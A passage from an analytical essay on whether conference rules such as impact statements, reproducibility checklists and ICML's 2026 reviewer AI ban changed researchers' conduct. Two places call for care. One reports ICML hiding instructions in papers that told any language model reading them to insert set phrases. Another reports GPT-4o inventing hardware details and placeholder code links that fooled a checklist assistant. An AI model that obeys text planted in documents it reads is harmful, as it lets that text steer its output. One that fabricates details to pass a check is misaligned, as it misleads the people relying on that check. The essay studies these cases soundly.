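Authors do have some reason to write more than the stock reply. ICML warns them that ethics reviewers will see the reply if someone later flags the paper. In its 2025 guidance, ICML also said that anyone using a dataset with copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement. The stock reply does not address it, so an author training an image generator on photographs from the web would need to add something specific.

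Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the stock reply, so it is unknown whether the typical ICML author now writes a paragraph or pastes in two sentences. A first estimate would be easy to get by searching the accepted papers, which are public, for the stock wording. It would be too low, because some authors change a few words. It also wouldn't distinguish authors who thought hard and found nothing worth saying from those who barely thought about it.

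Counting answers to the NeurIPS checklist, where authors now state whether they discuss both positive and negative impacts, would run into similar trouble. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "No", explaining that it mentions one benefit, reducing p-hacking (reworking an analysis until it gives a publishable result), but does not discuss harms. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answers "Yes". It includes an impact statement, but explains that the work is mostly theoretical and raises no societal or ethical concern. A tally would credit the second paper with more discussion than the first, although by the authors' own accounts it has less. Two papers cannot show how common either answer is.

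### What authors said about writing statements

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of the Canadian company Element AI ran an anonymous online survey of researchers about the new NeurIPS impact statement requirement and published the results as *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). Of the 50 respondents, 37 had submitted a paper to the conference.

Most respondents spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half spent less than one. Of the 37 who had submitted one, about 84% wrote it with only their co-authors, and the other six (16%) sought or accepted outside help. Even if the sample had been random, the true share who got outside help could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 31%. The sample was not random, because Abuhamad and Rheault circulated the survey through research channels and social media, and people with strong views may have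 been more likely to reply.

A two-hour statement adds very little to the time a project takes. A human-computer interaction professor told Do and colleagues, in their 2023 interviews, that AI researchers can finish a paper within three months of starting. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, so the statement would add 0.4%, far less than the one-third increase that would have closed the gap in the simple model of topic choice.

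More than three-quarters of the survey respondents who had submitted papers thought reviewers had ignored the impact statements. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, yet 43% were confident that their own was adequate. Most of those who spent under an hour on their statement had their papers accepted. Abuhamad and Rheault saw fewer rejections among people who had sought help, but only six people had, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

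Some respondents treated the exercise as a joke or a burden. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another admitted they had not been "particularly rigorous". A third predicted that statements would become a formality once authors could borrow from earlier papers. Four years later, ICML supplied a text that authors could copy. Other respondents valued the requirement because it made researchers think about the effects of their work.

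In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 56% of respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement and 44% accepted it. Some of the 56% may still have wanted authors to discuss consequences, since the question was about framing. Respondents complained that the term was too broad or that they were not qualified to assess social effects. When asked what would have helped, 92% chose examples of good statements. This supports Ashurst and colleagues' view that poor guidance, as well as indifference, kept the quality of statements down.

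### Whether anyone changed a project

Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the 2020 impact statements whether research had changed direction, and they recommended interviewing the people who wrote them. An author who had rejected a risky dataset months earlier could submit the same statement as one who never considered the risk. The researchers also judged that most authors wrote their statements near the end of a project, because the statements described its effects in retrospect. Much of the work was well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement, so the 2020 statements could hardly have changed the projects they described.

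The interviews by Do and colleagues are the closest thing to the study Nanayakkara and colleagues asked for, although they covered all of computer science. The 13 people whose experience of unintended consequences had affected later decisions described these changes:

- Three adjusted the project they were working on.
- Three found a new research direction.
- Three ended a project or dropped an idea.
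- Five consulted experts, including one of those who had ended a project or idea.

Real consequences led researchers to change their conduct, and some changed what they studied. One tested a content-sharing app, found that some users saw unsuitable material, and spent more time than planned on moderation. Another said a supervisor had turned down an idea at the start of a doctorate because it could have harmful uses. Such an early conversation can stop a project before anyone has invested in it.

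Judging by the research areas that Do and colleagues list, the six people who found a new direction or ended something worked on subjects such as accessibility, virtual reality and security. None of them was among the nine who worked mainly in AI. With so few people this may be chance, but it means the interviews provide little evidence about topic choice in machine learning. Do and colleagues also chose researchers whose work could lead to products for the public, so they probably heard about more real-world consequences than they would have from theorists.

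Interviewees called impact and ethics statements a first step, but a "superficial" one. One professor said that researchers treat them as a formality for getting published. A doctoral student compared them to a bandage on a deeper wound, because reviewers seldom take them seriously and they do not settle whether a project should go ahead. Another interviewee worried that authors might report a harm and then do nothing about it. Nishi and colleagues tracked resubmissions and found that this can happen even after a reviewer objects.

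Several interviewees thought somebody else was checking for social harm. They relied on their university's ethics board, but under US rules these boards are not supposed to consider a study's wider effects on society. Junior researchers often relied on their supervisors. Some professors thought students were well prepared because they had taken an ethics course.

Other researchers saw a problem with their work but continued it. One language researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and reasoned that this was partly why the agency had funded it. A more candid impact statement would have told readers about that use, but the project would still have gone in the same direction because of its funding.

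Two interviewees discovered harmful consequences only after publication and wanted to warn readers, but they could not revise the paper without retracting it or adding a substantial new contribution. An impact statement written for a conference describes what authors expect at the deadline, and these two had no practical way to correct theirs afterward.

Researchers could still use the 2020 statements to look for signs that writing one changed which topics people worked on. Ashurst and colleagues released the texts with authors' names and subject areas, so researchers could check whether people who wrote at length about a risk later published work on reducing it. But those people may already have cared about the risk. A fairer test would compare the later work of NeurIPS authors with that of similar researchers who published only at venues that did not require a statement.

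## Reporting before and after checklists

It is easier to measure whether reproducibility checklists changed reporting than whether impact statements are good, because most checklist questions are narrower. For example, anyone can check whether a paper names the processor its authors used, but readers can disagree about the quality of an impact statement.

Papers at the main conferences share far more code than they did before NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019. But code sharing was already growing quickly, and there is little sign that checklists in general sped up improvements in reporting. The main exception is that NeurIPS authors became much more likely to name their hardware.

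### Early reports from NeurIPS and language processing

In the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility program, authors filled in the checklist, the organisers asked for code, and volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reported that about 40% of authors said they had provided code when they first submitted. By the final version, 74.4% of accepted papers had code, up from less than half in 2018.

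The rise of about 25 percentage points in a year may not be due to the checklist alone, because NeurIPS had also introduced a new code policy. The organisers now expected but did not require code from accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. At ICML, 67% of final papers had code in 2019, even though the conference had no checklist. ICML had encouraged authors to submit code and told them it would count in decisions.

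Pineau and colleagues also found that, for many questions, papers whose authors answered "yes" had a higher acceptance rate. They warned that a paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations might explain this. Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the answers helped them evaluate the submission. The team wrote that they did not have "concluding evidence" that the program had improved the quality of papers.

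Language processing conferences introduced a similar checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared these answers with data from an earlier study, in which researchers had checked 50 papers from 2018 by hand. Authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced.

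Part of that increase may come from comparing two different measures. Outsiders checked the papers themselves for the 2018 figures, while the later figures rely on what authors reported about their own work. In the later data, 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to code. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of such claims. If the same fraction held in language processing, the true figure would be about a third. Chance alone could also make a figure from a sample of 50 papers wrong by up to 14 points in either direction.

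After the apparent initial rise, the answers hardly changed from one conference to the next, and Magnusson and colleagues concluded that reporting may have stagnated.

Submissions with more "yes" answers were also accepted more often in language processing, except those whose authors answered "yes" to everything. At each conference, the acceptance rate for those submissions was 3 to 10 points below average. Some of these authors had probably clicked through the form without reading it. Their lower acceptance rate suggests that reviewers were judging the papers and not the answers. A team with the time and computing power for thorough experiments can honestly answer "yes" more often and also tends to write a stronger paper, so submissions with more "yes" answers can have higher acceptance rates even if the checklist itself has no effect.

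### How carefully authors answer

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, did this for accepted papers in 2025, using a newer checklist that also covers ethics. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists of 3,214 papers.

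In the main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction. For example, some authors said they had not used or created any datasets or other research materials, then said they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao also looked at 2,074 cases in which authors had to explain a "no". In 45% of them, the explanation was missing or no longer than ten words.

Word counts are a crude test of carelessness, because a short answer like "Not applicable to our work" may be complete and true. The contradictions are better evidence, though a confusing form could have caused some of them. Authors were also more likely to answer "yes" to questions about experiments than to the one about potential risks, and over half did not say they had discussed such risks.

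Software may catch some of these mistakes. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model compared authors' draft checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements. But to find out whether papers changed after checklists were introduced, it is better to ignore the answers and compare papers from before and after.

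### Eleven years of papers at five conferences

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, did this on a scale that would have been impractical by hand. They collected 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024. These came from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. After setting aside purely theoretical work, they had 52,328 papers. A Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text of each one and looked for seven items:

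- **Open code.** A link to the code or a clear statement that the authors have released it. A promise to release it later does not count.
- **Open datasets.** At least one dataset that other researchers can get.
- **Dataset splits.** How the authors divided their data for training and testing.
- **Pseudocode.** A structured, step-by-step outline of the algorithm.
- **Hardware.** A specific processor or machine. "NVIDIA A100" counts, but "on a GPU" does not.
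- **Software.** The main programs used, with version numbers.
- **Experiment setup.** Settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step.

The team refined its instructions to the model on 400 papers that people had already coded, then checked the results by hand on 160 random papers. The model's coding matched the human coder's on 97.5% of papers for hardware and 93% for open code, but only 80% for experiment setup.

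| Share of empirical papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| Five or more of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

Authors can meet the dataset criterion by using a well-known public image collection, without releasing any data of their own. Most papers already met it in 2014, so the growth in papers with both comes mainly from code.

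Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They calculated this from the success rates in an earlier study, without rerunning any experiments. In that study, researchers had reproduced six of seven papers with both code and data (86%) and five of 15 with only data (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only data, which gives 0.64 × 86 + 0.27 × 33 ≈ 64%. The estimate therefore depends on 22 replication attempts and on the assumption that shared code was as useful in 2014 as in 2024.

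### Testing for a change in pace

To find out whether checklists had contributed, Coakley and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each item at each conference, one for the years before the checklist and one for the years after. Each line's slope is the average change in percentage points per year. If a checklist made reporting improve faster, the second slope should be higher than the first.

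They dated the change to 2019 at NeurIPS, 2021 at AAAI and IJCAI, 2022 at ICLR and 2023 at ICML. They included ICLR's optional reproducibility statement and ICML's guidelines, though both are weaker than a checklist that authors must submit.

The slope rose in 15 of the 35 comparisons (seven items at each of five conferences). If each slope were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 15 would rise 84% of the time (p = 0.84). At least 23 would have had to rise for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test therefore provides no evidence of a general acceleration.

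Another check is to compare the items that a conference asked about with those it did not. Coakley and colleagues list which of the seven items each conference covered. By their figures, the slope rose for 12 of the 26 items that organisers asked about (46%) and 3 of the 9 that they did not (33%). That gap is too small to mean much, since one more rise among the 9 would have brought the second figure to 44%.

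The long series also helps explain why the earlier reports looked favourable. Before 2019, the share of papers with open code at the five conferences was already growing by 4.2 points a year. If language processing had a similar trend, comparing 2018 papers with those from 2020 and 2021 would show a rise of roughly 8 to 13 points even without a checklist. The slope test accounts for such growth.

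### The exception: hardware at NeurIPS

Hardware was the only item whose slope rose at all five conferences, and by far the largest increase was at NeurIPS. The table shows the change in slope for every item at NeurIPS, in percentage points per year.

| Item at NeurIPS | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 | On the 2019 checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.81 | 11.74 | Yes |
| Experiment setup | −0.80 | 3.06 | Yes |
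| Dataset splits | 0.28 | 2.10 | Yes |
| Software | 0.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | 0.59 | No |
| Open code | 5.04 | 4.91 | Yes |
| Open datasets | 2.77 | 1.60 | Yes |

Five of the seven slopes rose, which is a better record than at any other conference but not strong evidence by itself. Of the 128 equally likely patterns of seven rises and falls, 29 have at least five rises, so chance alone would produce such a result about 23% of the time.

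The size of the hardware change is much harder to attribute to chance. At 11.74 percentage points a year, the share of papers naming their hardware would grow by 59 points between 2019 and 2024, compared with four points at the earlier rate.

One likely explanation is that NeurIPS asked a specific question that was easy to answer. Its 2021 template asked authors who had run experiments whether they had included "the total amount of compute and the type of resources used", and gave types of GPU, the processors that do most of the computation in training, as an example. Authors know which GPUs they used and can report them in a sentence. Sharing code takes more work, and a company may refuse permission. In 2026 NeurIPS still encouraged authors to share code but did not require it, and code sharing there grew at almost the same rate after 2019 as before.

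But easy questions did not lead to large increases elsewhere. AAAI and IJCAI also asked about hardware, and their slopes rose by only 0.9 and 1.6 points a year, respectively. All three conferences also asked about software versions, which are about as easy to report as hardware. The software slope rose by 2.0 points at IJCAI and 1.6 at NeurIPS, and fell slightly at AAAI.

Enforcement may have made the difference at NeurIPS. Under the conference's checklist instructions, copied in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI fitness coaching, organisers desk reject papers without a checklist and reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation. Authors can answer "no" if they give a short justification, but naming the processor is hardly more work than explaining its omission. Reporting of software versions may have risen less because the questions about experiments in the 2021 template did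 not mention them.

Researchers may also have become more interested in computing power as models grew. If that were the main cause, the share of papers naming their hardware should have risen similarly at ICLR, which attracts much the same kind of research but did not ask about hardware. That share grew by only 2.2 percentage points a year from 2022 to 2024. This comparison is the best evidence that something particular to NeurIPS was responsible for the rise there.

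Part of the rise might still come from how Coakley and colleagues measured it. NeurIPS authors now put the checklist in the same PDF as the paper, so the language model read it too. For one 2022 NeurIPS paper, the model counted the code as shared because the authors had answered "yes" to the checklist question about code, but the human coder disagreed. The model avoided this mistake with a 2024 paper whose checklist referred readers to a section on computing resources. It found no specific processor in that section and recorded the hardware information as missing.

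Under the team's instructions, a bare "yes" in the checklist should not count as naming the hardware. But if authors wrote "we used four A100 GPUs" only in the checklist, the model could count it. This would still be a real change in reporting, because readers would learn what hardware was used, but a smaller one than if authors had started describing it in the paper itself. Someone could measure the difference by removing the checklists from the PDFs and rerunning the analysis.

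Authors can name a processor without changing their experiments, so even a large effect on this item would not be evidence that their conduct changed. Of the seven items, the use of open datasets comes closest to measuring conduct, because it partly reflects which data researchers chose to work with. At NeurIPS, this use grew more slowly after the checklist than before.

### What the slope test could miss

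A checklist could raise reporting all at once without changing the slope. Suppose that 40%, 42% and 44% of papers report an item in the three years before a checklist, and 66%, 68% and 70% in the three years after. The checklist may have added 20 points, but the test would not detect this because the slope is two points a year in both periods.

Something like this may have happened with code in 2019. Across the five conferences, the share of papers with open code rose by 56 points between 2014 and 2024. The fitted lines account for about 17 points up to 2018 (four yearly gains of 4.24) and 29 points from 2019 on (five yearly gains of 5.76). That leaves roughly ten points for the change from 2018 to 2019, about twice the usual yearly gain. The estimate is rough because the fitted lines do not pass exactly through the values for the first and last years.

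A jump in 2019 would fit the sharp rise that Pineau and colleagues reported at NeurIPS. But the organisers of both NeurIPS and ICML were asking authors for code that year, and only NeurIPS had a checklist, so the requests for code are a more likely cause than the checklist. A better test would estimate the immediate jump and the change in slope separately for each conference.

The growth of any share has to slow as it nears 100%. The share of papers with open datasets had reached 91% by 2024, and its slope fell at three of the five conferences. Leaving this item out changes little, since 13 of the remaining 30 slopes rose. But the other shares face the same limit, so without checklists fewer than half of the slopes might have risen. The test treats rises and falls as equally likely, which makes a modest benefit harder to detect.

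Some of the later periods are also very short. The slopes after the change cover six years at NeurIPS, four at AAAI and IJCAI, three at ICLR and two at ICML. With two years, the slope is just the difference between one year's papers and the next. The hardware slope at ICML rose from 1.6 to 7.4 points a year, which might be due to its new guidelines or to one unusual year.

Counting rises and falls also ignores their size. The slope for open code at IJCAI rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 points a year, but this counts as much as the larger change in hardware at NeurIPS. Taking size into account still doesn't support checklists in general. Across all 35 comparisons, the slope fell by an average of 0.6 points a year. It rose by an average of 2.6 at NeurIPS, mostly because of hardware, and fell by an average of 1.4 at the other four conferences.

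The 35 comparisons are not independent either. Many researchers publish at several of these conferences, and a team that starts reporting its software versions may start reporting its settings too. Treating related changes as separate makes the data look more informative than they are. A count of 15 would be unimpressive even if all 35 comparisons were independent, so the dependence does not hide a positive result, but it does make a small benefit harder to rule out.

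Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for where authors choose to submit, so a conference's trends may partly reflect which authors started or stopped submitting there. Only randomised tests would remove this problem.

Organisers tend to adopt a checklist when many of the researchers who write the papers already care about reproducibility. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the checklists may have been a response to the movement toward open science. If so, some of the improvement would have happened anyway, and a conference that imposed the same checklist on a field with little interest in reproducibility might get a different result.

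## Randomised trials and natural experiments on publication rules

Machine learning conferences often run randomised trials. NeurIPS tells participants that its program chairs use them every year to measure the review process. But the large published trials are about how reviewers work. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned authors at these conferences to complete a checklist or write an impact statement, so the best evidence on such requirements comes from biomedical journals.

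One of those journals ran a trial in which authors had to complete a checklist, and only one of 38 items improved. Medical journals achieved much more when they refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The nearest evidence on topic choice is about research grants, and it suggests that moving established scientists to another subject is expensive.

### What random assignment adds

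*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of software that commented on reviews at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a group of language models pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for this feedback.

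Comparing all the reviews selected for feedback with all the others gives an effect of 14 words. Only chance separated the two groups, so their reviewers should be alike on average, both in conscientiousness and in other traits that nobody measured. Reviewers who revised after getting feedback made their reviews 80 words longer on average, while those who got feedback and did not revise added about two. This 78-word difference does not measure the effect of feedback, because people who revise tend to submit earlier and may be more conscientious, and some would have revised anyway, as 9.4% of the control group did.

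This intention-to-treat comparison keeps each review in its randomly assigned group, including 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, mostly because the software found nothing to improve. The control group also contains good reviews like these, so dropping them only from the feedback group would make the groups unequal. Thakkar and colleagues drop them when they report that 26.6% of reviews with feedback were updated, 17 percentage points more than in the control group. Including them probably reduces the difference to between 13 and 15 points.

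When researchers cannot randomise, they look for a natural experiment. This is an event, such as a new rule that takes effect on a specific date, that changes conditions for reasons unrelated to what people would have done anyway. The conclusions are only as reliable as the argument that those reasons are unrelated.

### A checklist assistant without a control group

The NeurIPS 2024 organisers tested a language model as a checklist assistant with volunteers, whom they sought through a blog post eight days before the abstract deadline. They called the test an experiment, but it was not a randomised trial. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* reports that 539 people registered and that the assistant received 234 checklists for 184 different papers. GPT-4 compared each of the 15 answers on a checklist with the text of the paper. It found something to improve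 in at least eight answers on every checklist, so its verdicts did little to distinguish careful authors from careless ones.

Authors used the assistant more than once for 40 papers. They had changed the explanation of at least one answer for 39 of these papers, and an answer itself for 22. More than half of the rewritten explanations were at least twice as long as before. Three authors switched from "no" to "yes" on error bars, which could mean that they had calculated some or had noticed some already in the paper.

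In the survey afterwards, 35 responses described specific changes. Fourteen were about explaining checklist answers better, which improves the form rather than the paper, and only six were about adding details of experiments, data or computing. Even the improvements to papers are hard to credit to the assistant, because authors revise heavily in the last week before a deadline. The team itself called for randomised experiments.

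The team also tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the explanations in up to three rounds without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. For example, GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware and supplied a placeholder web address for code, and the assistant gave both full marks. Current models would probably catch more of this, but authors can use the same models to write their explanations. Opening the link would be more reliable than reading the explanation.

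Conferences have since offered authors AI feedback on a much larger scale. ICML (2026) used a Google tool to provide it for about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline and surveyed the authors afterwards. NeurIPS (2026) offered authors the same tool and kept its comments out of the review process. Either programme would have been a randomised trial if the conference had assigned access by lottery and someone had also examined the papers that were not selected.

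### ICML's rules for reviewers

In 2026 ICML tested two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned their use. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned participants that the organisers might randomise some assignments.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised comparison of two ICML review policies, one permissive and one conservative. ICML received 24,661 submissions, and 16,877 main-track papers had authors who were willing to have them reviewed under the permissive policy. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to the conservative policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers they moved and 26.5% of the rest, a difference well within what chance would produce.

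The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who had no preference between the policies to one of the two. Of the 24,661 submissions, 940 had at least one reviewer from each group. On these papers, the permissive group's scores were 0.002 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6 (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), so a policy effect of even a tenth of a point is unlikely for them.

Many reviewers did not follow their policy, so the trial does not show that using a language model has no effect on a reviewer's judgement. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy, which banned models, admitted using one, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. The researchers ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of reviews from the randomised conservative group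 as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group.

If Pangram's detection is accurate, the choice of policy changed how roughly 13% of reviews were written. If AI help raised the scores in those reviews by half a point, the group's average would rise by only 0.06, which is inside the confidence interval. The trial therefore gives a precise estimate of the policy's effect on scores, but a much less precise estimate of the effect of AI help.

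The case also tested enforcement. ICML put hidden instructions in the papers under the ban, telling any language model that read them to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This method detected language model use in about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. The organisers then desk rejected 497 papers by offending reviewers who were also authors. Kim and colleagues count 398 such reviewers, while ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) gives 506.

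Losing a paper is about the harshest penalty a conference has, yet the share of reviewers who admitted breaking the ban was many times the share of reviews that ICML caught. The survey relied on volunteers, and the trap could only catch reviewers who gave the whole file to a model and left the phrases in. Still, a rule about what people do in private is hard to enforce, however harsh the penalty.

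In 2026, NeurIPS ran an experiment that randomly assigned each paper on a participating reviewer's list to one of three conditions: no AI help, free use of a built-in language model, or use of the model with guidance (NeurIPS, 2026). Area chairs were to rate the reviews without knowing the condition. No results had appeared by early December 2026. Both reviewers and authors had to consent, so the findings will apply best to people who are open to AI assistance.

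### A required checklist in animal research

The closest thing to a trial of the NeurIPS checklist took place at PLOS ONE, a large online journal. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) studied 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted between March and June 2015. The journal handled half as usual. For the other half, it told authors that their manuscript could not advance until they completed a checklist giving the page where they had reported each item. The items came from the ARRIVE guidelines, a widely endorsed standard for reporting animal research.

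Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the study. Two trained assessors scored each accepted paper without knowing which group it belonged to, and a third settled their disagreements.

None of the accepted papers complied fully with the guidelines, either in the control group (340 papers) or in the checklist group (332 papers). Full compliance is very hard to achieve, so the results for individual items are more informative. Of the 38 items, only the description of how the animals were housed and cared for improved, with 52.1% of papers complying in the control group and 74.1% in the checklist group.

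With about 335 papers per group and a correction for testing 38 items, the trial could reliably detect only a rise of roughly 15 percentage points or more, so it could have missed smaller improvements. Many organisers would be happy with a gain of five points from a form that takes them almost no effort. But the trial does rule out large gains across all 38 items.

The one success resembles the rise in hardware reporting at NeurIPS. Authors know how they housed their animals and can add the details in a sentence. But they have to randomly allocate animals to treatments, and hide the allocation from whoever measures the results, during the experiment. Authors who skipped these steps can only say so in the paper, and the trial found no significant improvement in reporting them.

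If authors did not send the checklist PLOS ONE required, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed. Most authors did complete one, but nobody compared it with the manuscript. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) suggests that unchecked forms can misstate what a paper reports. Of 250 papers from 2018, 18 claimed to comply with ARRIVE, and none of those fully did. Only three came with a checklist, and the researchers found inconsistencies between the checklists and the papers.

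Hair and colleagues cite research that found a better result at ten Nature journals, where reporting improved more than at comparable journals after the editors made a checklist compulsory at the first revision. By that stage, authors know the editors are interested in their paper and have a strong reason to comply. This was not a randomised trial, though, and the journals may have changed in other ways at the same time.

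### Refusing to publish unregistered trials

Researchers fill in a submission checklist after they have seen their results. Medical journals tried to bind them earlier through trial registries, where researchers publicly record what they plan to test and which outcome matters most, ideally before they have any data. Without that record, a team could measure ten outcomes and present whichever looked best. Even if the treatment did nothing, at least one of ten independent outcomes would pass the usual 5% significance test about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

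In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From July 2005, researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling the first patient. Those with a trial already under way had until 13 September to register it.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of trials in the main US registry rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. The registry had opened in 2000, so researchers added nearly three-quarters as many trials in five months as they had in the previous five years. Much of the increase was a backlog of trials already in progress. Companies were also under pressure after a scandal over unpublished antidepressant studies, and US law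 already required registration for some trials. But neither explains why registrations jumped around the journals' deadline.

Registered trials are not always registered properly. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 trials published in 2008. Researchers had registered only 147 (46%) before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 46 of those 147, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Checking that a registry entry exists takes a minute, but comparing it with the paper takes longer, and editors and reviewers often seem not to have done so.

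Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, asked whether results had changed as well. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

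The drop is far too large to be due to chance, and it is what one would expect if researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. That would be a change in conduct as well as reporting. But Kaplan and Irvin divided the trials at 2000, five years before the journals' deadline, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of refusing to publish unregistered trials. Other things also changed as registration became normal. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit, and earlier researchers may already have tested the most promising drugs. With 55 trials and no group that stayed unregistered for unrelated reasons, nobody can say how much of the drop registration caused.

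### The price of changing subject

None of these studies measured topic choice. The best evidence on that is still Myers's work on how scientists respond to targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In these competitions, the NIH names the subject and invites applications, which makes it possible to compare how strongly scientists respond to money with how strongly they prefer familiar work.

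Suppose a grant close to a group of scientists' past research attracts 20 applications, and an equally large grant on a more distant subject attracts 10. If the NIH has to quadruple the second grant to get 20 applications, that increase is the cost of drawing scientists to the more distant subject. Real competitions rarely allow such a simple comparison, so Myers estimated the trade-off with a statistical model of who enters. The model accounts for larger grants also attracting more rivals, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning. For part of the analysis, Myers grouped applications by disease area, scientific field and year, so that a generous year or a popular field would not distort the comparison.

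In the 2018 working paper, Myers estimated that moving a scientist's research subject by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies starting funds of about $330,000 a year. The standard deviation here measures how far apart research subjects typically are. Myers describes a shift of this size as "a qualitatively small difference", and it is much smaller than a move from cancer biology to neuroscience.

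A conference has no comparable sum to offer. The main incentive it controls is the chance of acceptance, which was about 27% at ICML in 2026. Even if the organisers accepted every safety paper, an author's chance would rise less than fourfold, by a factor of 3.8. The comparison with grants is rough, because a grant pays for the research while an accepted paper rewards it afterwards, and because machine learning researchers have no animals or laboratory equipment to replace. But it suggests that the switching cost in the earlier model of topic choice, about a third of the payoff from one safety paper, may have been too low for established researchers.

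Targeted funding may be worthwhile even when it is expensive. In the published version, Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Similarly, if a conference's safety prize attracted unusually able people, the organisers could get good papers from the few researchers who switched to safety, even if most of the field did not.

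### Checking, penalties and timing

The rules differ in whether anybody checked compliance, whether people who failed to comply lost a publication, and whether the rule applied before the work began. The comparison also includes a recent NeurIPS rule, which required authors who contributed a dataset to the evaluations and datasets track to describe it in a standard machine-readable file (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers checked for the file after the deadline and desk rejected papers that clearly lacked a valid one.

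| Rule | Did anyone check? | Did failure cost a publication? | Did it apply before the work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS ONE checklist, 2015 | No | No | No | One of 38 items improved |
| NeurIPS checklist | Reviewers could consult it | Only if the checklist was missing | No | Hardware reporting rose sharply, with little sign of a general effect |
| NeurIPS dataset file, 2026 | Yes, partly by software | Yes | No | Effect not measured |
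| Medical trial registration, 2005 | Existence of an entry, but often not its content | Yes | Yes, for new trials | Registered trials rose 73% in five months |
| ICML ban on reviewers' AI use, 2026 | Yes, but the trap missed most use | Yes, for reviewers with papers of their own | Yes, before reviewing | Less AI use, but 22.5% admitted some |

Registration had the most conditions in its favour and produced the clearest response, while the PLOS ONE checklist had the fewest and had almost no effect. That pattern fits the view that enforcement matters, but five cases that differ in many other ways are not enough to identify the cause. ICML's organisers announced their ban in advance and punished offenders severely, yet many reviewers broke it, which suggests that penalties alone are not enough. In the survey, reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use, under either policy, often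 blamed heavy workloads, time pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed.

Researchers responded most to the part of trial registration that was easy to verify. They created registry entries but often left the main outcome unclear or changed it later. Organisers who want to change conduct would do well to ask for something that they can inspect and that is hard to produce without doing the work. A dated plan or a working dataset comes closer to this than a "yes" on a form.

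Targeted grants are not in the table because the NIH did not require anyone to apply. But as with registration, scientists knew the terms before they started.

### From medicine to machine learning

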